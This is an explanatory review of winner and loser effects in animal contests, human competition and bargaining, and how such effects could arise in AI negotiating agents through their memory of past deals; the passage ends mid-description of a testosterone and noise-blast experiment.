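# Winner and loser effects in repeated AI agent interactions and negotiations

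## What a winner effect is and how an AI agent could have one

In many animals, an individual that has won a fight is more likely to win its next one (the winner effect), and one that has lost is more likely to lose again (the loser effect), even against a stranger of the same size. Yan, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Winner and loser effects*, pooled 168 effect sizes from insects, fishes, mammals and other groups, and found that past winners win about two-thirds of their later fights. The question of whether AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own) show similar effects is newer, and it now matters in practice because companies let such agents bargain for them.

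Suppose a packaging company has an agent that buys its cardboard. Each morning the agent negotiates with a supplier, and each evening it writes a short note on how the deal went. On Monday it asks for 12% off the list price and refuses to move, and the supplier gives in. The agent notes that holding firm worked. On Tuesday it reads that note and asks a new supplier for 15%. Monday's success may have caused the tougher opening, but cardboard may also have become cheaper overnight, or the agent might have asked this supplier for 15% anyway.

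The company in the cardboard case is invented, but the ingredients of the case all exist in practice. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, reports that companies can give an agent a budget and a set of rules and let it make the purchase. The start-up Lio says the negotiating agent it sells proposes each move for a human to approve and gradually learns the customer's preferences from that feedback. 鲍 relays this account, which concerns preferences rather than wins and losses, from an October 2026 interview in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*.

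### Pressing a claim and yielding

In bargaining, a party's reservation value is the worst deal it would accept rather than walk away. A concession is a move from one's previous offer towards what the other side wants. An impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal. In the repeated negotiations of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), for instance, agents vote on every proposal, and a game ends in impasse if no proposal gets enough votes within a fixed number of rounds.

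In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), buyers and sellers negotiated a price. The seller's reservation price, the lowest it could accept, was $225,000, and the buyer's, the highest it could pay, was $235,000. People usually settled near the midpoint. When the parties could exchange only offers, every language-model buyer opened at $225,000, while some of the model sellers revealed their own reservation price early. On an index of how rigidly a party holds its position, people scored about 0.60 to 0.65 and the small model GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.04.

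All of these measure assertiveness, meaning how hard an agent presses its own claim. In a negotiation, assertiveness appears in the opening demand, the size and speed of concessions, and the willingness to walk away. In a simpler setting, it can be a single choice. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. Biologists study much the same game as hawk-dove. *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (2013) lists what can happen when two animals want the same resource: they share it, one withdraws and leaves it to the other, or both escalate into a fight. Whether hawk, the assertive move, is wise depends on what the other player will do, so anything that changes an agent's expectations, including a remembered win, can change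 its choice.

Researchers differ on how broadly to define "winner effect". Smith and Dukas (2024), in *Winner and Loser Effects and Social Rank in Humans*, describe three usages. The narrowest covers only results: a past winner is more likely to win against new opponents. A broader one covers a tendency to behave aggressively after a win and submissively after a loss. Smith and Dukas themselves include every trait that changes after a contest. The first usage is too narrow for bargaining agents. An agent that becomes more assertive after a win may reach an impasse with a counterpart that won't concede, so its behaviour changes but its results get worse. A workable definition therefore includes both behaviour and results. A winner effect is a rise in an individual's assertiveness or chance of winning caused by having won before, with ability and opponent held equal. A loser effect is the corresponding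 fall caused by having lost.

"Held equal" requires a matched opponent, which is a new opponent of the same ability. It also requires a comparison group with no contest behind it. For assertive choices the two effects are then differences between rates:

winner effect = P(assertive | win) − P(assertive | no contest)

loser effect = P(assertive | no contest) − P(assertive | loss)

If agents that have just won open high in 60 of 100 negotiations, and otherwise identical agents with no history do so in 50, the winner effect is 10 percentage points. Comparing winners directly with losers would give only the sum of the winner and loser effects, without showing which group had changed. Studies that count wins have a built-in baseline, because an individual should beat a matched, inexperienced opponent half the time if experience has no effect. Lan and Hsu (2011), in *Prior contest experience exerts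 a long-term influence*, tested fish this way, against size-matched controls with no recent fight. There is no such baseline for how often an agent opens at 15%, so studies of bargaining agents need the comparison group.

### Why winners keep winning anyway

In a log of past negotiations, yesterday's winners may tend to win today even without a winner effect, as the following example shows.

Past winners can win more often than past losers even when their experience hasn't changed them. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 agents are strong and win 70% of their contests, while the other 500 are weak and win 30%. In the first round, 350 strong agents and 150 weak ones win. In the next round, these 500 winners win 290 times (245 wins by strong agents and 45 by weak ones), or 58%. The 500 losers, 150 strong and 350 weak, win 210 times (105 wins by each group), or 42%. The 16-point gap arises only because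 the first round sorted the agents by strength.

Longer winning streaks make this sorting effect stronger. Among agents with three straight wins, about 93% are strong, and the group wins its next contest 67% of the time. Yan and colleagues report a similar figure for animals, two-thirds, but sorting is a poor explanation for it because studies that assigned wins at random did not give significantly different results from studies that let the animals sort themselves.

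Random assignment separates the effect of winning from the effect of being strong. An experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether each agent faces an opponent it will beat or one it will lose to. Half the winners are then strong and half weak, and the same is true of the losers. If the experience had no effect, both groups would go on to win 50% of their contests against average opponents, so any gap between them must come from the experience. Matching competitors on a published ranking is less reliable. Smith and Dukas (2024) point out in *Winner and loser effects in humans* that training, sleep or mood may make a player slightly better than the ranking suggests in a given week, and the player would then win both matches for that reason.

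An AI agent can also win two negotiations in a row without the first win causing the second, because the firm may have switched it to a better model or rewritten its instructions before both. Firms may also give an agent more authority after it succeeds. According to 鲍, Lio's customers let its agents negotiate alone over a few thousand dollars at first and over hundreds of thousands once they trusted the agents more. An agent with more authority may well demand more, which would look exactly like a winner effect in the log even if the agent itself had not changed. A fair test has to hold the budget and the rules constant as well as the opponent.

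### Four things that look alike

So a rise in pressing or winning after a victory can have several sources, and they call for different evidence.

In the worked example, the source is lasting skill, because the agent was as good before the win as after it. AI agents differ greatly in skill. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supply contracts, found that the capability of the underlying model determines how much of the possible gain agents realise and how reliably they avoid contracts that are worse for them than no deal. Temperament can also last. In *LLM Rationalis?*, a seller running on GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 for rigidity, far above one running on GPT-4.1-mini, and neither score depended on earlier wins.

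With an opponent-specific effect, something does change, but only towards the party the agent beat or lost to. The cardboard agent might press Monday's supplier harder next month, on the ground that this supplier gave in once, and treat everyone else as before. A general effect carries over to opponents the individual has never met, and this is the one that biologists usually have in mind. Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, build the distinction into a simulation of animals that learn from their fights. Leaving aside what an animal can see of its opponent's strength, its preference for aggression is

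f × G + (1 − f) × S

where G is a learned weight that applies to every opponent, S is a learned weight for the present opponent alone, and f is the degree of generalisation. With f at zero, a victory over one rival leaves behaviour towards strangers untouched. As f rises, the same victory spills over to them, and in this model the spillover simply is the winner effect.

The difference between opponent-specific and general effects matters most in groups. A dominance relationship is a stable pattern in which one of two individuals usually presses its claim and the other usually yields. An opponent-specific effect can settle such a relationship between two individuals without changing how either relates to others. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) explains that with a general effect, a clash between two individuals also shifts each one's relationship with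 everybody else.

Justified learning is harder to set apart because it can also produce a general effect. Suppose none of the 1,000 agents knows whether it is strong or weak. Before the first round, each should give itself a 50% chance of being strong. After a win, it should raise that to 70% and expect to win its next contest with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, which is 58% again. The observer of the log misread this figure, but for the agent it is a correct forecast. If the agent bargains harder because of that forecast, the win has caused a rational change in its behavior. The agent may also have learned something about the market. A supplier that concedes at once may have a glut of cardboard, in which case asking the next supplier for 15% is sensible and has nothing to do with confidence.

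*Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects* (Perkes and Laskowski, 2025) simulates learners of this kind. Each agent has a fixed strength but only a rough estimate of it. It updates the estimate by Bayes' theorem after each contest, and puts in more effort when it thinks it is more likely to win. After a forced win against an equally matched opponent, agents won more than half of their contests against a new one, while after a forced loss they won fewer than half. Both effects appeared wherever effort and strength together decided the outcome, except when agents knew their own strength perfectly from the start. So sound inference under uncertainty can be enough to produce a real winner effect.

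Sound inference can be distinguished from a bare tendency to press harder after a win by checking whether the agent's response depends on how informative the outcome is. In the simulation, beating a stronger opponent raised an agent's estimate of itself more than beating a weaker one. A justified learner should respond in proportion to the information in the outcome, and not at all if it knows the outcome was arbitrary. Suppose an experimenter tells the cardboard agent that a coin toss decided Monday's deal. If the agent still opens higher on Tuesday than an agent that had no Monday deal, learning about its own strength or the market cannot account for the difference.

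### How the past reaches a language-model agent

A language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers set by training. An agent adds parts that let the model act. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, list memory, planning and tool use, and stress that an agent's behaviour depends on its history of interaction as well as on the model.

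A language-model agent's weights normally stay the same between encounters. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) emphasises that every session starts from the same frozen model, however many experiences the system has logged. The paper compares this to a person who writes a lesson in a diary and can use it only by looking it up, whereas a person who has absorbed the lesson has it available everywhere. Without its notes, an agent that has closed a hundred good deals is the same program as one that has closed none, while an animal brings its changed body and brain to the next fight.

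Such an agent can therefore have a winner effect only if it carries forward a record of past encounters, such as a transcript, a summary, a score or a stored lesson. The agent can get this record in three ways.

- The context window is the text a model can read when it produces its next output. If Monday's negotiation is still in it on Tuesday, the outcome can influence the new offer directly. This lasts only as long as the session.
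- A memory store keeps text outside the model and returns some of it to the context window for later tasks. The cardboard agent's evening notes work this way. They survive from day to day, but a note has no influence on a negotiation if the system fails to retrieve it.
- Further training changes the weights themselves. A tendency to hold firm could then persist with no note in sight. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that lessons stored like this are much harder to locate and delete than entries in an external store.

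Xu and colleagues write that deployed systems uncommonly make lasting changes to an agent's weights based on its own experience, so for now the two routes through text matter most. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) makes nearly the same three-way division, into working memory, explicit external memory and parametric memory.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends measuring the effect of experience by comparing an agent that has it with a matched agent that doesn't, on the same task. Animal researchers can only match similar animals, but an experimenter can run the same language model twice, with the same instructions and opponent, and change only the record of past interactions. The record can even describe a win in a negotiation that never took place, so lasting skill gained from that negotiation can't explain any difference in behavior. If deleting the record also removes the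 agent's extra assertiveness, the effect came from the text and not from a change in the model's weights.

There is some evidence that history can change how language-model agents treat strangers, but it concerns favouritism towards one's own group, so it bears on only part of the winner-effect mechanism. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) varied the number of past rounds an agent saw before choosing, from 0 to 20. With longer histories, the effect on favouritism grew steadily, and so did its transfer to strangers who carried a group label. The effect reached its ceiling after two rounds in some models and was still rising at 10 to 20 in others, while two models showed no effect under any wording of the task. A winner effect would require the same kind of transfer, with a history of wins making an agent more likely to press a claim against a stranger.

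## Winner and loser effects in animals

Biologists have tested whether a past victory changes how an animal treats a stranger, in species from spiders to pigs. Their standard experiment is a model for any fair test on AI agents. They disagree about what causes the effect, which matters here because some of the proposed causes could also apply to AI agents, while others require a body.

### Forcing a win or a loss

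The mangrove rivulus is a small killifish that fights readily in the wild and in the laboratory. The basic procedure in Lan and Hsu's experiment had four steps.

1. A random draw decided whether a fish would win or lose. A fish due to win met a much smaller rival that had already lost several fights. A fish due to lose met a much larger one that had already won several.
2. The two fish spent 15 minutes on either side of an opaque partition. An experimenter removed it, let one fish beat the other (usually in under a minute) and put it back. The fish's future opponent went through the same routine next to an empty compartment.
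3. Both fish then rested for about a day.
4. The experienced fish met that opponent, which had the same body length and no recent fight behind it. A fish lost once it had retreated for five minutes without hitting back.

Many experimenters simply let two animals fight, label them winner and loser, and test them again. This brings back the sorting effect. Lan and Hsu cite an estimate that the winner of such a fight is the better fighter 83% of the time. Matching the animals by size doesn't remove this effect, because two fish of the same length can differ in strength or stamina.

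Forced contests also have a drawback, because beating a small, habitual loser gives a fish little reason to raise its estimate of its own fighting ability. If real animals learn the way Perkes and Laskowski's simulated animals do, forced contests may produce a smaller winner effect than a hard-won victory would.

### Old and recent results in the mangrove rivulus

Lan and Hsu used this method to test whether an earlier win or loss changes how a fish responds to a new one. They raised 960 fish of five strains in isolation, so none had fought before the experiment. Two months before the final test, fish of equal size fought in pairs until one won, which sorted them into better and worse competitors. One month before the test, the researchers gave a random half of each group a forced win and the other half a forced loss. One day before the test, they gave one fish in each new pair a forced win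 or loss and gave its opponent neither.

The experiment combined two levels of ability, two types of experience a month before the contest and two types a day before it, giving eight treatments. Each treatment had 60 contests, for a total of 480, and no fish took part in more than one of these final contests.

Fish that had lost the day before were less likely than fish that had won to flare their gill covers first (a threat display), to attack first, or to win a contest that ended without mutual attacks. The size of these differences depended on the result of a contest a month earlier. Fish that had lost that earlier contest showed both a winner effect and a loser effect in all three behaviours. Among fish that had won it, the only effect was that those that had lost the day before won fewer of the contests that ended without mutual attacks.

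These are winner and loser effects in the strict sense, since chance assigned the experiences and the opponents were matched strangers. They concern which fish backed down. Of the 480 contests, 208 escalated into mutual attacks, and Lan and Hsu left the winners of those out of the analysis because they expected strength to decide them. Physical fights lasted longer between better competitors, but neither forced experience detectably changed their length. Winning and losing therefore seem to have changed the fish's readiness to fight but not their fighting ability.

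The contrast between old winners and old losers is harder to interpret because both fish in a pair always had the same experience a month earlier, so old losers only faced other old losers. Lan and Hsu conclude from the larger effects in those pairs that old losers react more strongly to a recent result. But the effects may instead be larger because the opponent, which had also lost a month earlier, gave way more easily to a confident rival, and the design can't distinguish between these explanations.

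### Other species and other tests

Oldham, Camerlink and colleagues (2020), in *Winner–loser effects overrule aggressiveness during the early stages of contests between pigs*, studied 255 pigs that fought one stranger at 10 weeks old and another at 13 weeks. In the second contest, pigs that had won the first began to display after about 21 seconds (37 for earlier losers), first bit after 59 seconds (105 for losers), and entered a mutual fight after 97 seconds (150 for losers). These times are for whichever pig in each pair acted first. Earlier winners also had about twice the odds of starting the displays and the biting. Pigs that came out of the first fight with many skin wounds were also much less likely to escalate further in the second.

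Three weeks later, past winners were more assertive than past losers. It is less certain that winning or losing caused the difference, because the pigs were not assigned to win or lose. In half of the first contests, one pig was about 20% lighter than the other, and Oldham and colleagues suggest that these results may count as forced. But the heavier pig won only 59% of these contests, so weight had limited influence on who won. The analysis corrected for weight, sex and a separate measure of each pig's aggressiveness, but differences in skill that those measures miss could still have contributed. The results therefore look like a winner or loser effect on assertiveness, but they don't prove what caused it.

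Experiments on rivulus have also separated general effects from opponent-specific ones. In *Opponent familiarity and contest experience jointly influence contest decisions in Kryptolebias marmoratus*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2014) first let pairs of equal-sized fish fight to establish a dominant and a subordinate in each pair. They then gave some subordinates a forced win against a third fish, and some dominants a forced loss. The next day, each fish met either its old opponent or a stranger with the same status as that opponent.

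Among subordinates that showed any aggression, those given the forced win were more likely to go beyond displays and attack, whether or not they knew the rival. The forced loss made dominants less likely to attack without a warning display, but only when they faced a stranger. That makes sense if animals use experience with others as a rough guide and drop it when they have better information, since a dominant fish already knows that it can beat its old opponent. The result for dominants rests on few fish, because only 31 of the 240 attacked without warning.

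None of this changed who won. Subordinates won 25 of the 240 second contests, and only facing a stranger clearly improved their chances. The experiment therefore found no winner effect under the narrow definition, which counts only results, but it did find a general winner effect on assertiveness under the broader one. Subordinates that challenged more aggressively and still lost received more attacks after they retreated.

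A win can also change behaviour in one situation and not in another. Zang, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates?*, housed male mosquitofish with a smaller or a larger male for 24 hours to make them winners or losers. Each male could then swim down a corridor towards a group of females. When a large rival sat in a transparent cylinder in the corridor, winners were more likely than losers to set out. With a juvenile in the cylinder, or nothing at all, Zang and colleagues found no clear difference. Winning had not made the males bolder in general. It had changed how they responded to a competitor. (The comparison was between winners and losers, so it doesn't show which of the two had changed.)

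Some studies find no effect. In *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle*, Lee, Head and colleagues (2013) staged two contests on consecutive days over a dead mouse, which these beetles need in order to breed. Among the 73 males with clear results in both contests, the first outcome did not predict the second. Size relative to the opponent mattered far more than age or social experience. The researchers did not assign the first winners and losers, so better fighters could win both times. This should, if anything, have created the appearance of a winner effect, so it is unlikely to explain the null result. A sample of 73 would probably have revealed an effect in which winners win two-thirds of their next fights and losers one-third, but it could easily miss a smaller one. Lee and colleagues also note that earlier work found winner and loser effects in burying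 beetles of matched size. Their own males met opponents of random size, and large differences in size may have masked the effect of experience.

Young, Craven and colleagues (2026), in *Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa*, reported a similar limit in hissing cockroaches. Males that had just won a fight did no better than others against rivals 10 to 25% heavier. The study had only 33 contests across three groups, so it could have missed even a large effect.

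### How large the effects are and how long they last

In the studies that Yan and colleagues pooled, past losers lost about two-thirds of their later fights, and past winners won about the same share. This goes against an old assumption that losing has the stronger effect. According to Perkes and Laskowski's summary of the evidence, some species respond more to wins and others more to losses, with no general bias either way.

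Their simulation shows how such differences can arise even if wins and losses change an animal's estimate of its own size by the same amount. Suppose an animal of size 50 faces a rival of size 50. If a loss lowers its self-estimate to 25, it sees itself as half the rival's size. If a win raises the estimate to 75, it sees the rival as two-thirds of its own size. The ratio of the smaller size to the larger is further from 1 after the loss, so an animal that sets its effort by that ratio will respond more to losing. Other rules for setting effort can reverse the bias.

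According to Lan and Hsu, the effect of a loss usually lasts longer than the effect of a win. How long these effects last varies widely across species.

| Animal | How long the effect lasted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Field cricket | Win: about 20 minutes | Young and colleagues |
| Pumpkinseed sunfish | Win: less than an hour | Lan and Hsu |
| Three-spined stickleback | Win: less than three hours. Loss: began to fade after six | Lan and Hsu |
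| Copperhead snake | Loss: undetectable by seven days | Lan and Hsu |
| Mosquitofish | Gap between winners and losers: at least a week | Zang and colleagues |
| Pig | Gap between winners and losers: at least three weeks | Oldham and colleagues |
| Mangrove rivulus | Less than four days in an earlier study, more than a month in a later one | Lan and Hsu |

Both figures are for the same species, rivulus, so method must account for some of the difference between them. The earlier study tested winners and losers against opponents with no recent contest. Lan and Hsu also compared pairs of past winners with pairs of past losers, which makes a small difference easier to detect. After a month, the pairs of past losers still took longer to display and to attack.

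In the simulation by Perkes and Laskowski, a forced win raised an agent's estimate of its own size. The increase shrank quickly as the agent fought other opponents, but after 100 more contests the average estimate was still slightly above the agent's true size. An experiment with a moderate number of animals would usually miss such a small difference. If an effect is reported to last three hours, that may only be how long it took to become too small for the study to detect.

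### A revised estimate of one's own ability

One explanation of these findings is justified learning, in which an animal treats each result as evidence of how well it fights. A simple version needs only a count of wins and losses.

Let p be the animal's chance of beating a typical rival. The animal is unsure of p, and a Beta distribution describes its uncertainty. This is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b, and whose average is a / (a + b). With a = b = 1 the curve is flat, so every value of p is equally likely. Each win adds 1 to a, and each loss adds 1 to b. After w wins and l losses, the animal's estimate is

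(1 + w) / (2 + w + l)

A beginner starts at 1/2, and one win takes it to 2/3 or one loss to 1/3. An animal with ten wins and ten losses is also at 1/2 (11/22). Another win takes it only to 12/23, or about 0.52, so a win moves the beginner almost eight times as far.

More generally, if m is the current estimate and n the number of past contests, then

rise after a win = (1 − m) / (n + 3)

fall after a loss = m / (n + 3)

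The effect shrinks with experience because the denominator grows. The numerators also imply that a win should matter most to an animal that expected to lose, and a loss to one that expected to win.

The beginner's 2/3 is the belief it should hold after an open contest. It happens to equal the share of later fights that past winners win in the pooled studies, but that share measures actual results, which a belief can affect only through behaviour. An animal that expects to win will display sooner and hold out longer, and its rival may then give up first.

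Perkes and Laskowski used their simulation to test how experience affects the winner effect. They gave agents up to 50 contests that alternated between wins over smaller opponents and losses to larger ones, so that the agents gained experience while their estimates stayed roughly level. They then forced a win and tested each agent against a new, equal opponent. The winner effect weakened with experience in agents that followed Bayes' theorem. It stayed strong in agents that used a cruder rule, which adjusted the estimate after each result but did not track its uncertainty.

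### Whether experience shrinks the effect

The rivulus experiment only partly tests this prediction, because every fish had been through two contests before its final day of training. The fish therefore differed in the kind of experience they had, but not in the amount. The Beta account still gives definite numbers for that case.

| Two earlier results | Estimate | After a further win | After a further loss |
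|---|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| One win, one loss | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Two losses | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The gap between the last two columns is 0.20 in every row, so yesterday's result should have mattered equally to all the fish. Instead, it mattered much more to those that had lost a month earlier. The month-old winners fit the account better. Fish with two wins should gain little from another win and suffer more from a loss, and these fish did show a loser effect and no winner effect. But by the same reasoning, fish with two losses should barely react to a third, and the month-old losers showed a clear loser effect in every behaviour that Lan and Hsu tested.

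The order of events also doesn't matter in the Beta account, so the two-month-old result should have counted as much as the one-month-old result, but it had no detectable influence on how the fish responded to the latest result. Lan and Hsu suggest that it had either faded or been replaced by the newer experience. Adding forgetting to the account would explain this. It would not explain why past losers were more sensitive to both wins and losses, unless a change in a low estimate affects behaviour more than the same change in a high one. Lan and Hsu suggest that losing makes a fish pay more attention to other fish.

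The pig results raise a similar doubt. Between the two contests, more than half of the pigs joined a new group of strangers, which usually leads to fighting. If pigs simply kept count, these encounters should have diluted the effect of the first contest. The gap between past winners and past losers remained, perhaps because, as Oldham and colleagues suggest, the pigs treated a one-on-one contest as a different kind of event. But the analysis did not test whether the gap was smaller among the regrouped pigs, so some dilution may have occurred.

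Not everyone who favours the estimate account expects experience to weaken both effects. Fawcett and Johnstone (2010), in *Learning your own strength*, modelled animals that are either strong or weak and must find out which. Lee and colleagues explain that young, inexperienced animals in this model start out aggressive because they have much to gain from learning early that they are strong. They should therefore respond more to losses, and older, experienced animals more to wins. Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern in their beetles but found so little winner or loser effect that experience had hardly anything to modify. The "experienced" males had also only spent a day with other males, without a carcass to fight over.

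The direct test would copy the simulation: give some animals no earlier contests and others ten or twenty with balanced results, force one more win or loss, and compare the responses. Perkes and Laskowski argue that finding no difference between the groups would be strong evidence against Bayesian learning. A weaker effect in experienced animals would be less decisive, because the cruder rule can sometimes produce that too. Such an experiment takes months with fish, but researchers can run it on a language-model agent just by editing its record of past contests.

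### Hormones and neural circuits

The other kind of explanation is physiological. Winning may change an animal's hormones or the connections in its brain, and the change may then make it more aggressive.

The best-known candidates are the androgens, hormones such as testosterone. *Androgen modulation of social decision-making mechanisms in the brain* explains that androgen levels respond to an animal's perception that it has won or lost, so the response comes too late to help in that contest and can only be useful in later ones. Experiments on cichlid fish support this. Past winners won about 90% of their later contests, but blocking the winner effect reduced their success to chance. *Aminergic Control of Social Status in Crayfish Agonistic Encounters* reports that the drug that blocks the effect is an anti-androgen, which is evidence that androgens help cause the effect rather than merely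 accompany it.

However, giving androgens to losers did not reverse the loser effect. If winning and losing simply raised and lowered one hormone, the extra androgen should have helped. The two effects seem to depend on partly separate processes, at least in cichlids, so researchers who find one can't assume the other.

The chemistry also differs between species. *Aminergic Control* reports that injecting inexperienced crayfish with serotonin made them more likely to beat larger opponents, much as a previous win does, while injecting them with octopamine, a related signalling chemical, made them more likely to lose to smaller ones. Octopamine has the opposite role in crickets. Young and colleagues cite experiments in which drugs that block its receptors removed the winner effect. *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine* quotes the argument that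 the effects are probably more than a by-product of any one hormone, because vertebrates and invertebrates show similar effects even though they control aggression by different physiological means.

The rivulus is another exception. Most of these fish are hermaphrodites, and *Sexual phenotype drives variation in endocrine responses to social challenge* notes that winning and losing changed hermaphrodites' later contest behaviour without changing their androgen or oestrogen levels. Existing hormone levels may still matter. Earley, Lu and colleagues (2013) studied this in the same species in *Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states*, and Oldham and colleagues report that rivulus with high cortisol and testosterone were less susceptible to both effects.

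A brief hormone surge can't by itself explain an effect that lasts for weeks, but it might cause a longer-lasting change. *Testosterone pulses paired with a location induce a place preference* describes wild male California mice that received three testosterone injections at their nests. They spent more time at the nest than males given a placebo, and the change lasted for days after their testosterone had returned to normal. The experiment measured where the mice spent their time, not how they fought, so it supports only one part of the mechanism.

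Changes in the brain could last longer. *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) studied mice in the tube test, in which two animals meet head-on in a narrow tube and one has to back out. Activating an area in the prefrontal cortex made a mouse win at once, and inhibiting it made the mouse lose. The lasting effect of past wins depended on the connections to this area from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* reviews evidence that repeated winning strengthened these connections and that strengthening them artificially made mice dominant. Zhou and colleagues also found that the same circuit carries dominance from one kind of contest to another.

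Of these mechanisms, this one is the most similar to training that changes a language model's weights, because both alter the strength of connections. The only cause that an agent with fixed weights could share with animals is the other one, a revised estimate of its chances of winning.

In animals the two explanations may describe the same process. An animal has to store its estimate somewhere, and it could do so in a hormone level or a strengthened connection. Perkes and Laskowski suggest checking whether testosterone changes more after a dramatic win or loss than after an expected one, as it should if hormones track the estimate.

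## Past outcomes in human competition and bargaining

People rarely settle conflicts by fighting, so most research on human winner and loser effects uses sport, games and negotiation. Confidence matters more in negotiation, where a person who asks for more may get it, than in chess, where feeling sure of winning helps little because the moves decide the game.

### Thousands of games per player

Online chess controls for skill unusually well because the website Lichess pairs strangers with similar ratings (numbers that summarise their past results). It also assigns the colours at random. In *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis*, Gee, Seese and colleagues (2025) studied fast games in which each player has one minute for all their moves. They picked 40 players from each of three rating bands (1700–1900, 2000–2200 and 2300–2500) and added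 25 grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. The lowest band alone included 590,253 games, or about 16,400 per player.

Their model gives a player's chance of winning the next game as

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × recent + c × white + d × rating gap))

where a is the player's own baseline, "recent" is the player's latest result or results minus their usual win rate, "white" is 1 when the player has the white pieces, and "rating gap" is the player's rating minus the opponent's. If b is above zero, a player who has just won is more likely to win again. The model estimates b for each player and also an average for each band. Only games from the same session count as recent, which means that each game started within five minutes of the one before.

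The average b was close to zero in all four groups. The grandmasters' average was slightly positive, but its margin of error included zero. For individual players in the lowest band and among the grandmasters, having won the previous game instead of losing it changed the estimated chance of winning by between −2 and +3 percentage points. Facing an opponent rated 100 points lower had a much larger effect, raising a 50% chance to 59% in the lowest band and to 63% among grandmasters. In the animal studies that Yan and colleagues pooled, the chances of winning for past winners and past losers differed by about 33 percentage points. The chess results changed little when Gee and colleagues used the last ten games instead of the last one, or switched to three-minute games.

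In an earlier version of the paper, Gee and colleagues describe a permutation check. They took the last 1,000 games of some of the players, shuffled each player's results 1,000 times to remove any influence of one game on the next, and fitted the model to every shuffled series. In the lowest band, the estimates from the real games resembled those from the shuffled ones. The match was looser among grandmasters, which Gee and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model suits strong players less well. The check has little power to detect small effects. With about 500 wins and 500 losses, chance alone typically moves the gap between the two by three percentage points. The main analysis is better evidence because, with 16,000 games, chance typically moves the gap by less than one point.

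The analysis could still miss an effect for two reasons. The model assumes that wins and losses have equal and opposite effects, so its estimates would be wrong for a player who responds to only one of them. Players also decide when to stop. If those shaken by a loss log off, the games that follow losses come mostly from people who took the loss well.

The estimate account from the previous section also predicts a near-zero result for these players. For someone who has won half of 8,000 games, one more win should raise their estimate of their own chances by only about 0.006 percentage points. These players can also look up their rating, so they have little left to learn about their strength. The chess data therefore don't show whether people who are still unsure of their ability have a winner effect. A player's first few dozen games would be more informative, but ratings are least accurate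 then, so differences in skill would again confound the result.

### Close sets and assigned winners

Page and Coates (2017), as summarised by Smith and Dukas, found that among professional male tennis players of similar rank, the winner of a close tie-break (the short game that decides a level set) was more likely to win the next set. Women showed no such pattern. The outcome of a close tie-break is nearly random, so it depends much less on skill than the outcome of an ordinary set does. The men's result resembles a winner effect but can't establish a general one, because the tie-break winner may have been in better form that week, and even a real effect could be specific to the opponent, who is the same in the next set.

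Smith and Dukas avoided both problems by deciding at random who would win. In their first experiment, 219 students played two rounds of a shooting game, apparently against two different students in another room, but both opponents were computer programs. The first was easy for half the players and hard for the rest, and the second was moderately difficult for everyone. A player's score was the number of times they eliminated the opponent minus the number of times the opponent eliminated them. A round ended after 40 eliminations by either side or after 15 minutes. Assigned winners averaged +21 in the first round, and assigned losers averaged −20.

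In the second round, the assigned winners did better. The published variance figures imply a gap of about four points on a scale from −40 to +40. Smith and Dukas report an effect size of d = 0.25, but that number matches Cohen's f, which is half of d when two groups are equal in size. The gap is therefore about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

Their second experiment replaced the fight with a reading test. The 166 participants first answered questions on easy or hard passages, and then received invented feedback that they had scored in the top or bottom tenth of test takers. On a second set of passages, the same for everyone, the "top" group did slightly better. The evidence here is weaker (p = 0.04), and the size of the effect depended on how much people said they usually read. Men and women did not differ detectably in their response to winning or losing in either experiment.

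This is the best evidence that people show winner and loser effects on results, because chance assigned the outcomes and the second opponent was new. But there was no group without a first contest, so we can't tell whether winning helped or losing hurt. A hard first round may also tire people or give them worse practice, apart from any effect of losing. Smith and Dukas also excluded five assigned losers who won, probably some of the best players in that group, which would slightly widen the gap between the groups.

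Novelty and the margin of victory may explain the contrast with chess. The students won or lost a single game against strangers by a wide margin, while the chess players had just finished one close game out of thousands, so the students should revise their estimates more. But the studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't confirm this.

### Testosterone and noise blasts

Researchers have also looked for a hormonal winner effect in people, with mixed results. *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome* (Oxford, Tiedtke and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which 47% of studies found testosterone raised in winners and lowered in losers, 49% found no such difference and 4% found the reverse. Oxford, Tiedtke and colleagues suspected that the type of contest mattered and designed a large experiment to test this.

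Researchers randomly assigned 326 people to win or lose a ten-round reaction task, either alone or in a team of two. Their opponents, always of the same sex as the participants, appeared in pre-recorded videos that participants believed were live. Designated winners won eight rounds and designated losers won two. Before each round, participants chose how loud a blast of noise their opponent would hear if the opponent lost, and the researchers used this setting to measure aggression.

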